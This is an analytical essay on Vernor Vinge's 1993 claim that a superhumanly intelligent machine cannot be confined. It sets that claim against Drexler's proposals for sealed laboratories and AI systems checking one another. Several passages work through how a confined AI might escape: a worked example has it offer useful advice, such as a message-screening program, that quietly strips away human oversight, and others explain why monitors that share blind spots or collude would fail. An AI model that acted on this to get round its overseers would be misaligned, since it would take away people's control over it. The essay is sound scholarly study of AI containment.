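# Vinge's 1993 argument that a superhumanly intelligent machine cannot practically be confined

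## What Vinge argued in 1993

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued that people could not practically keep a superhumanly intelligent machine confined. The argument takes up roughly a paragraph of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper on a larger subject. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than the reader and let only a little data through. Given some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would escape by giving the captors advice. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would be in the same position.

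Confinement is appealing because a machine that can only output results might still produce inventions, proofs and plans, while people keep the power to decide which of them to use. Vinge was responding to someone who had proposed roughly this.

### The symposium and the Singularity

Vinge wrote the paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. Aerospace engineers from NASA Lewis and its contractors made up much of the audience. The organizers wanted speculative, long-term ideas. According to the foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), they chose four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec and Vinge, who was in the mathematical sciences department at San Diego State University. Stewart Brand, who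 introduced the magazine version of the paper, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), in *Whole Earth Review*, listed Vinge's specialties as distributed computing and computer architecture. Brand also mentioned Vinge's 1981 story "True Names", which inspired early online pioneers, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which won a Hugo Award in 1993.

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival, through technology, of minds more intelligent than human ones. He called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because such minds would then drive technical progress themselves, including by making still more intelligent minds, with each step taking less time than the one before. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to a computing conference, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, and that the Singularity didn't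 require anything to become infinite. He meant that the rules would change and that what came afterwards would be harder to predict than the results of any earlier technology.

Vinge did not claim the word "singularity" as his own. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported that John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, only faster, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential feature. He first used the idea in print in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to the list on his website, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

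Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers could "wake up" with it; large networks together with their users could do the same; a person and a computer could become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists could improve the human brain. The confinement argument applies only to the first, a computer that is intelligent in its own right, because in the other three people are part of the intelligence and there is no separate machine to confine.

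Vinge based his forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought the range reasonable ten years later, in comments that accompany a reprint titled *Technological Singularity* in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). In the same comments, he wrote that the strongest argument against a Singularity was that people might build sufficient hardware but never learn to organize software on that scale.

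### Good's docile machine

The idea of the machine in Vinge's paper goes back to the "ultraintelligent machine" of the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined it as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

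Good welcomed the prospect of a superhumanly intelligent machine and opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building one early. But he said it would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's condition is strange because it has people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would have to trust its advice on the subject where bad advice would harm them most. Vinge does not remark on this, although the prisoner in his own argument escapes by giving advice.

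Vinge said that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". A machine of that kind would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The comparison doesn't settle whether people could confine such a machine, a question Vinge takes up two pages later. Rabbits did not build human beings and never had the chance to decide what the first ones could see, touch or send out, but the builders of an ultraintelligent machine would have that chance.

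### Where the argument stands in the paper

The confinement passage is in a section titled "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", which Vinge begins by allowing that the Singularity may never happen. Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued that machines cannot think, and some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If those researchers were right, the hardware of 1993 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

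But Vinge held that if it can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

The remaining possibility is to build a superhuman machine and confine it. Vinge cites Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) for the view that people could restrict such machines so that "their results can be examined and used safely". He describes this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution", and he rejects it: "I argue that confinement is intrinsically impractical."

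Having rejected confinement, Vinge asks how bad the time after the Singularity could be if it "can not be prevented or confined." He answers that it could be pretty bad. Human extinction is one possibility, he writes, and perhaps not the most frightening, given how people treat animals. He then turns to what he calls intelligence amplification, the raising of human intelligence through networks and interfaces. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer but admits that he did not find it so. Confinement is the last plan he considers for keeping people in charge of a separate superhuman machine, and had he thought it workable, much of what follows in the paper would have been less urgent.

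### The house and the masters

Vinge attributes two methods of restraint to Drexler and answers each separately. The first, physical confinement, keeps the machine from acting on the world except through a limited flow of data. The second, confinement by rules, builds limits on conduct into the machine's mind. Vinge's example is Asimov's Laws, the commands that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories.

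Vinge uses an analogy to argue that physical confinement is impractical. Suppose you are "confined to your house" with "only limited data access to the outside", where your "masters" are, and they think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge has "little doubt" that within some years you could produce "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

Most of the argument depends on a few details of wording. The prisoner has *limited* access to the outside, and could hardly have none, because Drexler's captors want results that they can examine and use. Vinge specifies that the years are "your time", meaning the prisoner's. The prisoner thinks one million times faster than the captors, so a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds outside, and five years of planning takes less than three minutes of the captors' time.

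The prisoner escapes by giving the captors "helpful advice", a phrase Vinge puts in quotation marks. The advice looks useful, and may be, but acting on it "incidentally" frees the prisoner, as a side effect of something the captors wanted for another reason. Vinge gives no example of such advice. He also doesn't say why the prisoner would want to leave, or what happens if the captors read the advice but don't act on it. He relies on readers' confidence that they could come up with something themselves, given years to think and such slow captors.

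Vinge calls confinement "intrinsically impractical", which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. "Intrinsically" means the problem lies in the arrangement itself, so a more secure enclosure would not solve it. A one-paragraph thought experiment is weak support for that claim, and much of the later dispute over confinement is in effect about whether the word "intrinsically" is justified.

Vinge discusses confinement by rules more briefly. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than unrestrained ones, so human competition would favor the more dangerous models. This argument is about what rival builders would do and does not depend on the story of the prisoner in the house, so someone could accept either argument while doubting the other.

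In Vinge's story, the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the captors. Retellings sometimes say thousands of times faster, perhaps because the paper uses similar figures for other things. Early on, Vinge writes that human beings solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection". Just after the passage on confinement, he imagines an obedient servant with "1000 times your capabilities in every way", which is what he thinks Asimov's Laws would give us if they worked. The difference between a thousand and a million is large. At a ratio of one thousand, a year of the prisoner's time would take almost nine hours outside, long enough for the captors to confer.

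### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house has a human mind that runs faster than normal. Vinge calls this *weak superhumanity*, and says such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. *Strong superhumanity* means a mind better than a human one in kind, which nobody could get just by "cranking up the clock speed". He admits that he cannot say precisely what it would be like, but he uses the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed to suggest that speed alone may never produce a better kind of mind. Near the end of the paper, he speculates that strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, might copy and merge parts of themselves, and might have selves that grow or shrink with the problem at hand.

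Not everyone at the symposium accepted this distinction between speed and quality. In the panel discussion printed in NASA's proceedings, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked why anyone should expect learning programs to become smarter than people as well as faster. Moravec answered that "with more memory and more speed, you are smarter", because a faster mind can handle bigger problems in the time it has. Landis replied that people admire Einstein for discovering relativity and would have been just as impressed if it had taken him fifty years. An audience member observed that the first adding machine had already beaten people for speed at one task.

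The story of the house does not depend on which side of that exchange is right, because it assumes only speed. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong one. Oddly, he still argued against physical confinement entirely from the weak model. He seems to have chosen it because it is the easier case to contain, though he does not spell out the inference that if captors cannot hold even a fast human mind, they should not expect to hold anything better.

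### Two versions of the passage

The paper exists in two main versions. One appeared in the NASA proceedings, and the copy on Vinge's own website has the same wording. The other is a revision printed in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Brand recounts that when he asked Vinge for something on the Singularity for the magazine, Vinge mentioned the symposium paper, then revised it and sent it. Vinge described the differences as slight, and they are slight over the whole paper, but they matter more in the confinement passage.

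| | Symposium text | *Whole Earth Review* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prisoner | "confined to your house" | "locked in your home" |
| The masters | one million times slower | one million times slower |
| What the prisoner comes up with | "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free" | "a way to escape" |
| Drexler on superhuman machines | they are coming soon and threaten "the human status quo" | they are coming soon |
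| Drexler's remedy | "rules or physical confinement" | "we can confine such transhuman devices" |
| Comparison with Good's machine | "with a dose of caution" | absent |
| Rules would have to be | "strict enough to be safe" | "strict enough to be effective" |

The magazine text's phrase "a way to escape" could mean anything, including a flaw in the lock, so a reader who knows only that version might reasonably take the argument to be about engineering and answer it with a stronger box. In the symposium text, the prisoner escapes by providing the service the captors keep a prisoner for, and a stronger box doesn't obviously prevent that.

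Vinge also presents Drexler's position less favorably in the magazine. In the symposium text, Drexler sees the danger and proposes two remedies, rules and confinement. In the revision, Drexler agrees that the machines are coming and thinks that people can confine them, but Vinge gives no sign that Drexler considered them a threat. Vinge then introduces rules after the story of the house, as "another approach to confinement" rather than as part of Drexler's proposal.

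Both texts remain in circulation, along with mixtures of them. The reprint in *The Transhumanist Reader* credits the symposium paper but uses the magazine's wording of the passage, including "a way to escape". Vinge's 2003 comments in the reprint do not discuss the house analogy. A forum post, *satchlj's shortform*, quotes a hybrid in which the prisoner is "locked in your home" and still gets out through "helpful advice".

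## Drexler's proposals, which Vinge was answering

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology. He expected people to build "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that place atoms according to a program, and he thought some of them would be able to copy themselves. The book gives less space to artificial intelligence, but Drexler connects it to nanotechnology. He expected assemblers to build very fast computers, and machine minds running on those computers to design better assemblers. He discusses fast machine minds in chapter 5, the dangers and the technical defenses in chapter 11, and political strategy in chapter 12.

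### Where the factor of a million comes from

Drexler estimates that brainlike electronic hardware would run about a million times faster than a brain, based on a comparison of their parts. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell acts on the next, responds in thousandths of a second, and the experimental electronic switches of the 1980s were already many millions of times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 meters per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler uses the smaller ratio, the one for signal speed, because a machine built like a brain can go no faster than its slowest step allows.

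The signal speeds are realistic. A million times 100 meters per second is a third of the speed of light, and signals in ordinary cable travel faster than that, although they can be much slower in the very thin wires inside a chip. Drexler calls the comparison crude. Synapses change their structure as a brain learns, so a real substitute would need more than switches. He imagines a tiny computer and an assembler next to each switch to make the same changes.

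Drexler also estimates that assemblers could pack the whole device into less than a cubic centimeter, and that the shorter signal paths would make it more than ten million times as fast as a brain. This is about right too, because a human brain takes up roughly 1,400 cubic centimeters, and shrinking it to one would shorten every path about elevenfold. He uses the lower figure of a million because a faster machine would be hard to cool.

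All of this concerns hardware. The estimate of a machine mind's speed assumes that somebody has already copied the brain's organization well enough to produce a mind, which is a much bigger assumption than any in the arithmetic.

### The machine the size of a coffee mug

Drexler's conservative design is a block of sapphire about the size of a coffee mug, with cooling channels running through it. It uses fifteen megawatts of electricity, and three tons of water a minute carry off the heat and come out boiling hot. Every ten seconds it does as much design work as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

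The figures are consistent with one another. Fifteen megawatts is a million times fifteen watts, which is slightly below the usual figure of about twenty watts for a human brain. That much power would heat three metric tons of water a minute by about 72 degrees Celsius, enough to bring cool water close to boiling. The water would have to move through a pipe as wide as a mug at roughly ten meters per second, which is fast, but Drexler specifies high pressure.

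At a million times human speed, ten seconds allows ten million seconds of thinking, or nearly 2,800 hours. An engineer who worked eight hours every day of the year would put in 2,920 hours, and one who took weekends and holidays off would put in about 2,000. So Drexler's claim about the engineer's year is right, and slightly understated for an engineer with ordinary working hours. In an hour the machine would do between 340 and 500 years of work. The claim also agrees with Vinge's example, in which a full year for the prisoner takes 32 seconds of outside time, since the engineer works only a third of the day.

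The arithmetic can't establish that design work grows in proportion to thinking time. The most obvious obstacle is the need for experiments, which Drexler expects to slow the machine only a little.

Vinge may have taken the number from Drexler, since he cites *Engines of Creation* and uses the same factor. But he gives no derivation and introduces the figure with "say", as people do with round numbers. Any computer scientist who compares nerve signals with electronic ones will also arrive at something like a million.

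Drexler's fast machine is far from confined. Optical fibers carrying as much data as a million television channels link it to other AI systems, to engineering simulators and to assemblers that build its designs for testing. Vinge describes a mind that is just as fast but has almost none of these connections.

Drexler's automated engineer and Vinge's prisoner may also know different things. Drexler distinguishes technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds, and he does not think an automated engineer needs to be good at the second. A system that knew a lot about materials such as sapphire but very little about people would be poorly equipped to write advice that manipulates them. Vinge asks readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, so his prisoner understands people from the start.

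### What the sealed laboratories contain

The most elaborate container in the book is the "sealed assembler laboratory" of chapter 11. Drexler wanted people to be able to experiment with assemblers without any risk that a self-copying machine would escape and, in the worst case, destroy the biosphere. The laboratory is about the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. Its central work space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a strong diamond shell and a small incendiary charge surround this space. If anything breaks through a sensor layer in either direction, the charge goes off and heats the contents until nothing inside can survive.

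The laboratory's sealed sphere holds molecular machinery. The computer that runs the experiments for the user sits outside the sphere, in the base of the device, and Drexler does not propose to confine it.

People would benefit from the work through a second device, the limited assembler, which can make only what its program allows. Someone would design a useful thing in a sealed laboratory, and limited assemblers would make it for use outside only after the public had reviewed its safety. Drexler writes that the point is "the chance to pause between design and release". This closely resembles the view Vinge attributes to him, that people can examine the results of superhuman machines and use them safely. Vinge may have had these laboratories in mind and applied the idea to intelligent machines instead of molecular ones, though nothing in his paper confirms it.

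If Drexler did extend the idea of a sealed laboratory from self-copying machines to minds, it does not work as well for minds. A sealed laboratory stops matter from leaving but lets information out freely. That is enough to contain a self-copying machine, because a description of one on a screen can't consume anything, but a mind can do harm through information alone, as Vinge's prisoner does.

Drexler had little faith in walls. He thought somebody would eventually build dangerous replicators outside any laboratory, and that hiding behind a barrier would then be a "brittle" method, since "no fixed wall" could hold against large-scale, organized malice. He preferred what he called active shields, automated defenses that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. He wanted to use fast machine minds to design them. If the leading power spent a year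 running automated engineers that worked a million times faster than people, it could base its shields on a million years' worth of engineering. Drexler's defense therefore depends on the same kind of speed that Vinge attributes to the confined machine.

### AI systems that check one another

Drexler regarded machine intelligence as a danger in itself. In chapter 11, he writes that AI systems working together would be able to out-think whole societies and might "accumulate enough knowledge and power to displace us" if people did not prepare. He proposes to prepare by making such machines "law-abiding citizens". This goal concerns how they behave among people, and his methods for reaching it come from reliability engineering.

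The first of these is redundancy. Drexler imagines a bridge that needs five cables to hold it up and has six. Each cable breaks about once a year, and a crew can replace it within a day. The bridge falls only if two cables break on the same day, which happens about once in 24 years. With ten cables, six would have to break on the same day, and the expected wait is tens of billions of years. The web edition of the book notes that a reader found a problem with Drexler's mathematics here, but the principle that a few spare parts can make a system far safer is sound.

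Redundancy works only if the parts fail independently. Ten cables with the same flaw might all snap in the same storm. Drexler therefore adds diversity of design. He points to computer scientists who had several programmers write the same program separately and then let the programs vote on the answer, so that the other versions would outvote a mistake in one.

For AI this means using many differently designed systems and having them check one another's work. Suppose each of three checkers misses a dangerous proposal one time in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a million. If they share a blind spot, the second and third checkers add nothing. Programs written by separate teams can still share a blind spot when the problem itself is misleading, and a hostile, intelligent machine would make its proposal misleading on purpose. It could also wait until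 the other systems were weak.

Drexler also argues that speed favors safety, because fast minds have "more time for second thoughts". A machine that can review a decision for what feels like a month, while its users wait less than three seconds, has time to catch careless mistakes. This is a reasonable point about error, but it does not help with a machine that has bad intentions, which could use the same time to improve a harmful plan.

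Drexler argues mostly by analogy that machines can police machines. Immune systems hold off germs, police hold off criminals, and courts restrain other institutions. He argues that in each case the two sides are of similar kinds and the defender has the advantage of home ground, and he infers that AI systems can control AI systems. He devotes about a sentence to that conclusion, so his case for it is no more developed than Vinge's case against confinement.

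### How fairly Vinge summarized the book

A plan to isolate AI systems would belong in Chapter 12, where Drexler reviews the strategies open to governments. He rejects voluntary restraint by researchers because others would continue the work, and local bans because they would give the lead to more repressive states. A worldwide ban would be nearly impossible to verify, because ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps with no natural stopping point, and nobody could be sure about "some hacker in a basement". Enforcing a ban by conquest would be worse, and a balance of power would be unstable because a lag of one day might be fatal. He recommends that the democracies keep a comfortable lead, build trustworthy institutions and develop active shields, with Soviet cooperation if possible.

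The tactics Drexler lists for gaining time are sealed assembler laboratories, limited assemblers and secrecy about how the first assemblers were made, all of which are for nanotechnology. The chapter does not propose isolating AI systems.

Vinge is right that Drexler expected superhuman machines and thought them dangerous. He is also roughly right that Drexler proposed rules for them, if "law-abiding citizens" and the institutions around them count as rules, though Drexler relied more on machines watching one another than on commands built into any single machine. Vinge's summary is misleading about physical confinement. Drexler proposed confining molecular machinery, and in chapter 5 he gave the fastest mind he imagined an enormous data connection.

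Vinge cites the book, but he could have had another source for Drexler's views. In a 2018 London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that he had put off writing up his ideas about AI for decades, so he may well have shared unpublished ideas with people in the meantime.

Despite the mismatch, Vinge's argument applies to anyone who does propose to lock up a fast mind, but it leaves Drexler's better idea unanswered. The story of the house has one prisoner, guarded only by slow human beings. A second machine, as fast as the first, could read every message before the humans did, which would remove the million-fold gap in speed between prisoner and guard. The humans would then have to trust the second machine, and Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it faces a version of the same difficulty. Drexler's answer would be to use many machines, different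 enough that no single failure or bad intention could affect them all.

### What Drexler has argued since

Drexler eventually developed that answer at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposes looking instead at the tasks AI systems perform, and calls the resulting model "comprehensive AI services". He argues that a large collection of services could together do anything a superintelligent mind could, including developing new services. Agents that pursue goals would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

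*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service in this model as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Such a system might be far better than any person at designing a protein, but it would stop when the design was done, so it would not have years in which to influence its captors.

A limit on the time allowed for each task could fail, though. At Vinge's ratio, a task that takes one minute of clock time gives the machine almost two years to think, so a limit that seems strict to the people confining it could still be long enough for everything it needs to do. They would have to limit computation instead, along with what the system can carry over from one task to the next.

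The 2019 report also returns to machines that check one another. Drexler discusses superintelligent oracles, hypothetical AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions, and argues that people can readily keep them from colluding. People could put the same question to several systems with different training and knowledge, give them no way to communicate, and have some criticize the others' answers. A deception would then have to hold up across all of them. This applies the design diversity of 1986 to advice, and it answers Vinge more directly than anything in *Engines of Creation*. It has the same weak point as the bridge cables, because the argument needs independent systems, and many copies of one model, or several models trained on much the same text, are not independent.

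Another objection is that people would want something that a collection of bounded services doesn't quite offer. Someone who wants money, for example, would pay a lot for a system that could earn it with no fixed task and very little supervision. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a reader who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, calls the ideas important but expresses skepticism about many of the conclusions. Even if Drexler is right that capable AI doesn't have to be a lasting agent, people may build such agents because they are useful.

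Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that its abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although systems based on large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He was assessing his own work, and the model is abstract enough to fit many outcomes, which makes its fit a weaker success than a correct specific prediction would have been.

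Drexler's more recent essays go further in the same direction. He is now at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, according to his page *About the Author*. "Orchestrating Intelligence", a June 2025 essay listed on his site *AI Prospects*, argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialized role among AI systems. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* describes "compound" systems, in which dozens of models may start up on demand, do a short task together and leave no lasting entity behind. Evolution gave animals a drive to preserve themselves because those without it left no descendants, and he thinks people wrongly expect the same drive in machines, which came about differently. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a commentator's guide, treats this rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking.

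Drexler has since moved some distance from the politics of chapter 12. In 1986 he wanted the democracies to keep their technological lead and saw no stable alternative. In his May 2025 essay "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", he favors cooperative stability because the course of AI development is so uncertain.

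## The argument step by step

Vinge tells the story of the house in two sentences, and readers supply much of the argument themselves. Written out for a machine, it has seven premises:

1. The prisoner is at least as able as a human being. Vinge states this by making the prisoner "yourself".
2. The prisoner thinks *s* times faster than the captors. Vinge states this and sets *s* at one million.
3. The prisoner wants to leave. Vinge leaves this unsaid.
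4. The prisoner keeps running long enough to find a way out. Vinge half states this: he gives the prisoner "a period of years" but no reason why the captors would allow it.
5. Some of the prisoner's output reaches the captors. Vinge states this when he grants "limited data access to the outside".
6. The captors act on what they read. Vinge leaves this unsaid.
7. The captors cannot tell advice that would free the prisoner from advice that would not. Vinge leaves this unsaid too.

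Vinge mostly describes the setting. He does not say what the prisoner wants or how the captors behave, and most people who doubt the conclusion will examine those omissions first.

The seven premises together don't quite imply that the prisoner would escape. Even if the prisoner wanted to leave and the captors were easy to fool, there might be no advice that would both appeal to the captors and let the prisoner out. Vinge addresses this gap only by writing that "there is little doubt" the prisoner could come up with such advice.

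Vinge also writes "could", which is a claim about ability. Reading the passage as a prediction that the prisoner will escape requires the premise that it wants to. But the passage can also be read as a warning that captors can't rely on confinement, which requires only that they can't be sure the prisoner *doesn't* want to leave. The second reading seems better because it requires much less knowledge of the machine's mind.

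Doubts about the premises add up. If each of the seven had a 90 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 48 percent. The premises aren't really independent, because a more capable machine will also write advice that is harder to see through. Even a 48 percent chance of escape would be ample reason to call confinement impractical.

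### What "incidentally" adds

The word "incidentally", in the symposium text, makes it much easier to believe that the captors couldn't tell the dangerous advice from the rest.

Suppose the captors have too few people to read the prisoner's messages, and they ask the prisoner for help. It designs a program that sorts the messages, flags the doubtful ones and makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. The captors test the program for a month, find that it works and move most of the readers to other jobs. The prisoner has told them nothing false, but far fewer people now read its messages, and a program it designed reads the rest.

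A lie would have been easier to catch than sound advice with a dangerous side effect, because people normally test advice by checking whether it does what they wanted, and sound advice passes that test. To find the side effect, the captors would have to work out every other consequence of using the program, and those consequences are endless. They would also have to recognize the dangerous one, which in this example looks like a saving on wages.

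Vinge puts "helpful advice" in quotation marks, which may suggest that the advice only seems helpful. The scenario works either way, but sound advice is harder for the captors to resist, and its success gives them a reason to act on the next message.

Vinge's prisoner spends years working on the problem, so he evidently plans to escape, and his release is not incidental to him. Taken literally, though, "incidentally" also covers a release that nobody planned. Captors might give a useful machine a little more data and control each year because each step benefits them, until they no longer confine it in any real sense. This unplanned version matters too, because it doesn't require the machine to want anything.

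The magazine's wording, "a way to escape", leaves out the premises about output and what the captors do with it. The story then supports Vinge's conclusion less strongly, because builders can repair a faulty lock. If the problem with confinement is intrinsic, the way out has to be something the captors can't remove without losing what they built the machine for, such as its advice.

### What "intrinsically impractical" claims

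Vinge argues that confining a superhuman machine is intrinsically impractical. This is a much stronger claim than that confinement was difficult with the methods of 1993, which later engineers might have improved. A secret that ten thousand people need for their daily work is impractical to keep in the same sense. No law of logic or physics rules out keeping it, but a better safe won't help, because people have to take the secret out of the safe to do their jobs.

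*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) makes the stronger claim of impossibility in its title and draws on computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot compute. Impossibility results in that field typically show that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, though someone may still find the answer for a particular one. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers often prove that particular programs will. So confinement might be impossible to guarantee in general and still work well enough in practice. It might also be possible in principle but too impractical for anyone to use, which is closer to what Vinge had in mind.

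The same paper describes the extreme case of complete isolation, with the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. People would then forgo its enormous potential benefits. Vinge's wording allows for this. Captors could probably hold a machine that nobody ever consulted, but they would have little reason to build it. (Whether anything between a sealed cage and an open channel is safe enough is a large question in its own right.)

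Later writers have restated Vinge's claim in both stronger and weaker forms. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, goes further than Vinge did, quoting the story of the house as an example of a general consensus that such confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain". Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, report Vinge as saying that confinement is impractical "in the long run". They agree that it is no long-term solution, but value it as a way to test machines while developers work on making them safe. Vinge did not say "in the long run", and in his story the escape takes years for the prisoner but only minutes outside. The addition is reasonable, however, for a machine that thinks no faster than its captors, because the escape would then take years outside too.

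The story gives limited support to the word "intrinsically". It describes one arrangement, in which slow human captors read advice from a single prisoner, apparently on any subject. It doesn't cover captors who accept only answers they can check mechanically, or who have a second fast machine read everything first. To justify the word, Vinge would have to show that every useful arrangement leaves a similar way out, and he doesn't attempt to.

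"Impractical" is easier to defend, because it depends on how much failure people can tolerate. A shopkeeper can tolerate a lock that fails once in ten years. Vinge thought that human extinction might follow if superhuman machines escaped, so confinement could be impractical even if it held most of them.

### From a fast mind to a better one

The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, but Vinge wants his conclusion to cover strong superhumanity too. Extending it seems obvious, because a better mind can presumably do whatever a fast human can.

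As a claim about ability, this is true if "better" means better at everything. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets that standard by definition, if persuading a jailer counts as intellectual work. Vinge defines strong superhumanity more loosely, so a mind could qualify by being far better than any human at physics and still be poor at predicting what a tired reader will do with a memo. Drexler's automated engineer had roughly these strengths and weaknesses.

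The step also assumes that the better mind is just as fast. Vinge mentions a "far-fetched possibility" that people could build a human-equivalent machine on weak hardware if they accepted one that was "literally slow". A strongly superhuman mind on such hardware would have better ideas than the prisoner in the house but much less time to think. Most people who worry about superintelligence reasonably assume that it would have both speed and quality of thought.

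The bigger problem is that the two minds may want different things. Even if a mind that is better in kind could escape any confinement that a fast human could, it doesn't follow that it would try. Readers expect the fast human to try because people generally hate being locked up, and the other mind might not share that feeling. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) cautions that a superintelligence may think very differently from a human, and raises the possibility of one with no inherent motivations at all. Such a machine might never write the advice that would free it, even if it were able to.

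Some of the best support for this objection comes from Vinge's own paper, though he doesn't apply it to his example of the prisoner in the house. When he discusses raising human intelligence, he worries that "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" make people treat competition as deadly, and he suggests that a creature built from scratch might be "a much more benign entity" than one with its origins in "fang and talon". The prisoner is human and has all of that baggage. Elsewhere Vinge imagines human-equivalent minds inside larger systems, some of them very humanlike but with a dedication to their work "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". A mind like that could be as clever as the prisoner and not care whether it was confined.

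Defenders of the argument can repair this step by giving a reason to escape that applies to almost any mind. Yampolskiy summarizes one such proposal, from Steve Omohundro, who used economic theory to argue that intelligent machines will want to acquire resources and protect themselves. *Superintelligence Safety* retells an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people tell a superintelligence to make as many paper clips as possible and it ends up turning the whole world into them. That machine has no feelings about being confined, but it would want to get out because there is more metal outside.

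If this reasoning is right, the conclusion does extend to strongly superhuman machines. But it then depends on a theory about goals, which needs its own defense, and the reader's intuitions about being locked up no longer support it.

Captors know roughly what a human prisoner wants, and they could offer some of it, such as company or a release date. They would have much less idea what to offer a superhuman mind with different wants, or how to tell whether it was content. This makes it harder to predict whether such a mind will try to escape.

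### Imagining oneself as the prisoner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories like this one "intuition pumps". In Brockman's *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (1996), he explains that "they're not arguments, they're stories", and that they work by getting people to say "Aha!" He thinks most of the great stories in philosophy, including Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon, are "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid".

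Dennett coined the term to criticize John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules, so well that people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer running a program wouldn't understand Chinese either. In his notes, Vinge recommends the reprint of Searle's essay in *The Mind's I*, a book Dennett edited with Douglas Hofstadter, because the reprint includes "an excellent critique".

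Searle and Vinge both put a human being where the machine would be, in a closed room with messages going in and out. Searle's readers find no understanding of Chinese in the room because the person inside has none, and Vinge's readers find cunning and a wish to leave because they would have both themselves. In each case, what the author wants to establish about the machine is already true of the human in its place.

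Dennett doesn't think a story is flawed just because it is an intuition pump. In a talk for Big Think, he discusses "Mr. Puppet", a man whom scientists designed to be a kind of psychopath and who then commits a crime. The story's inventors expected him to object that it was just an intuition pump. He replies that intuition pumps can be good but that this one is bad. He sets out to show this by "turning the knobs", or changing the details to see which ones produce the reaction, starting with the scientists' evil intent.

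Changing the details of the house example can change the reader's intuition. If the prisoner is a novelist who has longed for years of quiet, the urge to escape fades, although the prisoner is as clever and as fast as before. If the captors instead belong to an unfamiliar species that the prisoner knows only from a few short messages, it is much less obvious what advice they would follow, because the reader's confidence came from a lifetime among people. Vinge's word "masters" also matters, since it puts the reader on the prisoner's side. If the prisoner were a poisoner and the captors were nurses, readers would probably think about precautions.

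Slowing the prisoner to ordinary human speed weakens the story less than one might expect. Real prisoners have sometimes talked guards into helping them without any speed advantage. This suggests that the story's force comes more from the captors' weaknesses than from the prisoner's millionfold speed advantage, although a faster prisoner would presumably do better.

The most revealing change to the story is to make the reader one of the captors, which is the position humans would actually be in. A captor who reads a message on a screen can consult colleagues or ignore it, so escape looks far from certain. That impression is also unreliable, since people who fall for frauds usually thought they would notice one. But because the outcome seems obvious when the reader imagines being the prisoner and doubtful when the reader imagines being a captor, the story is weak evidence about what would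 happen.

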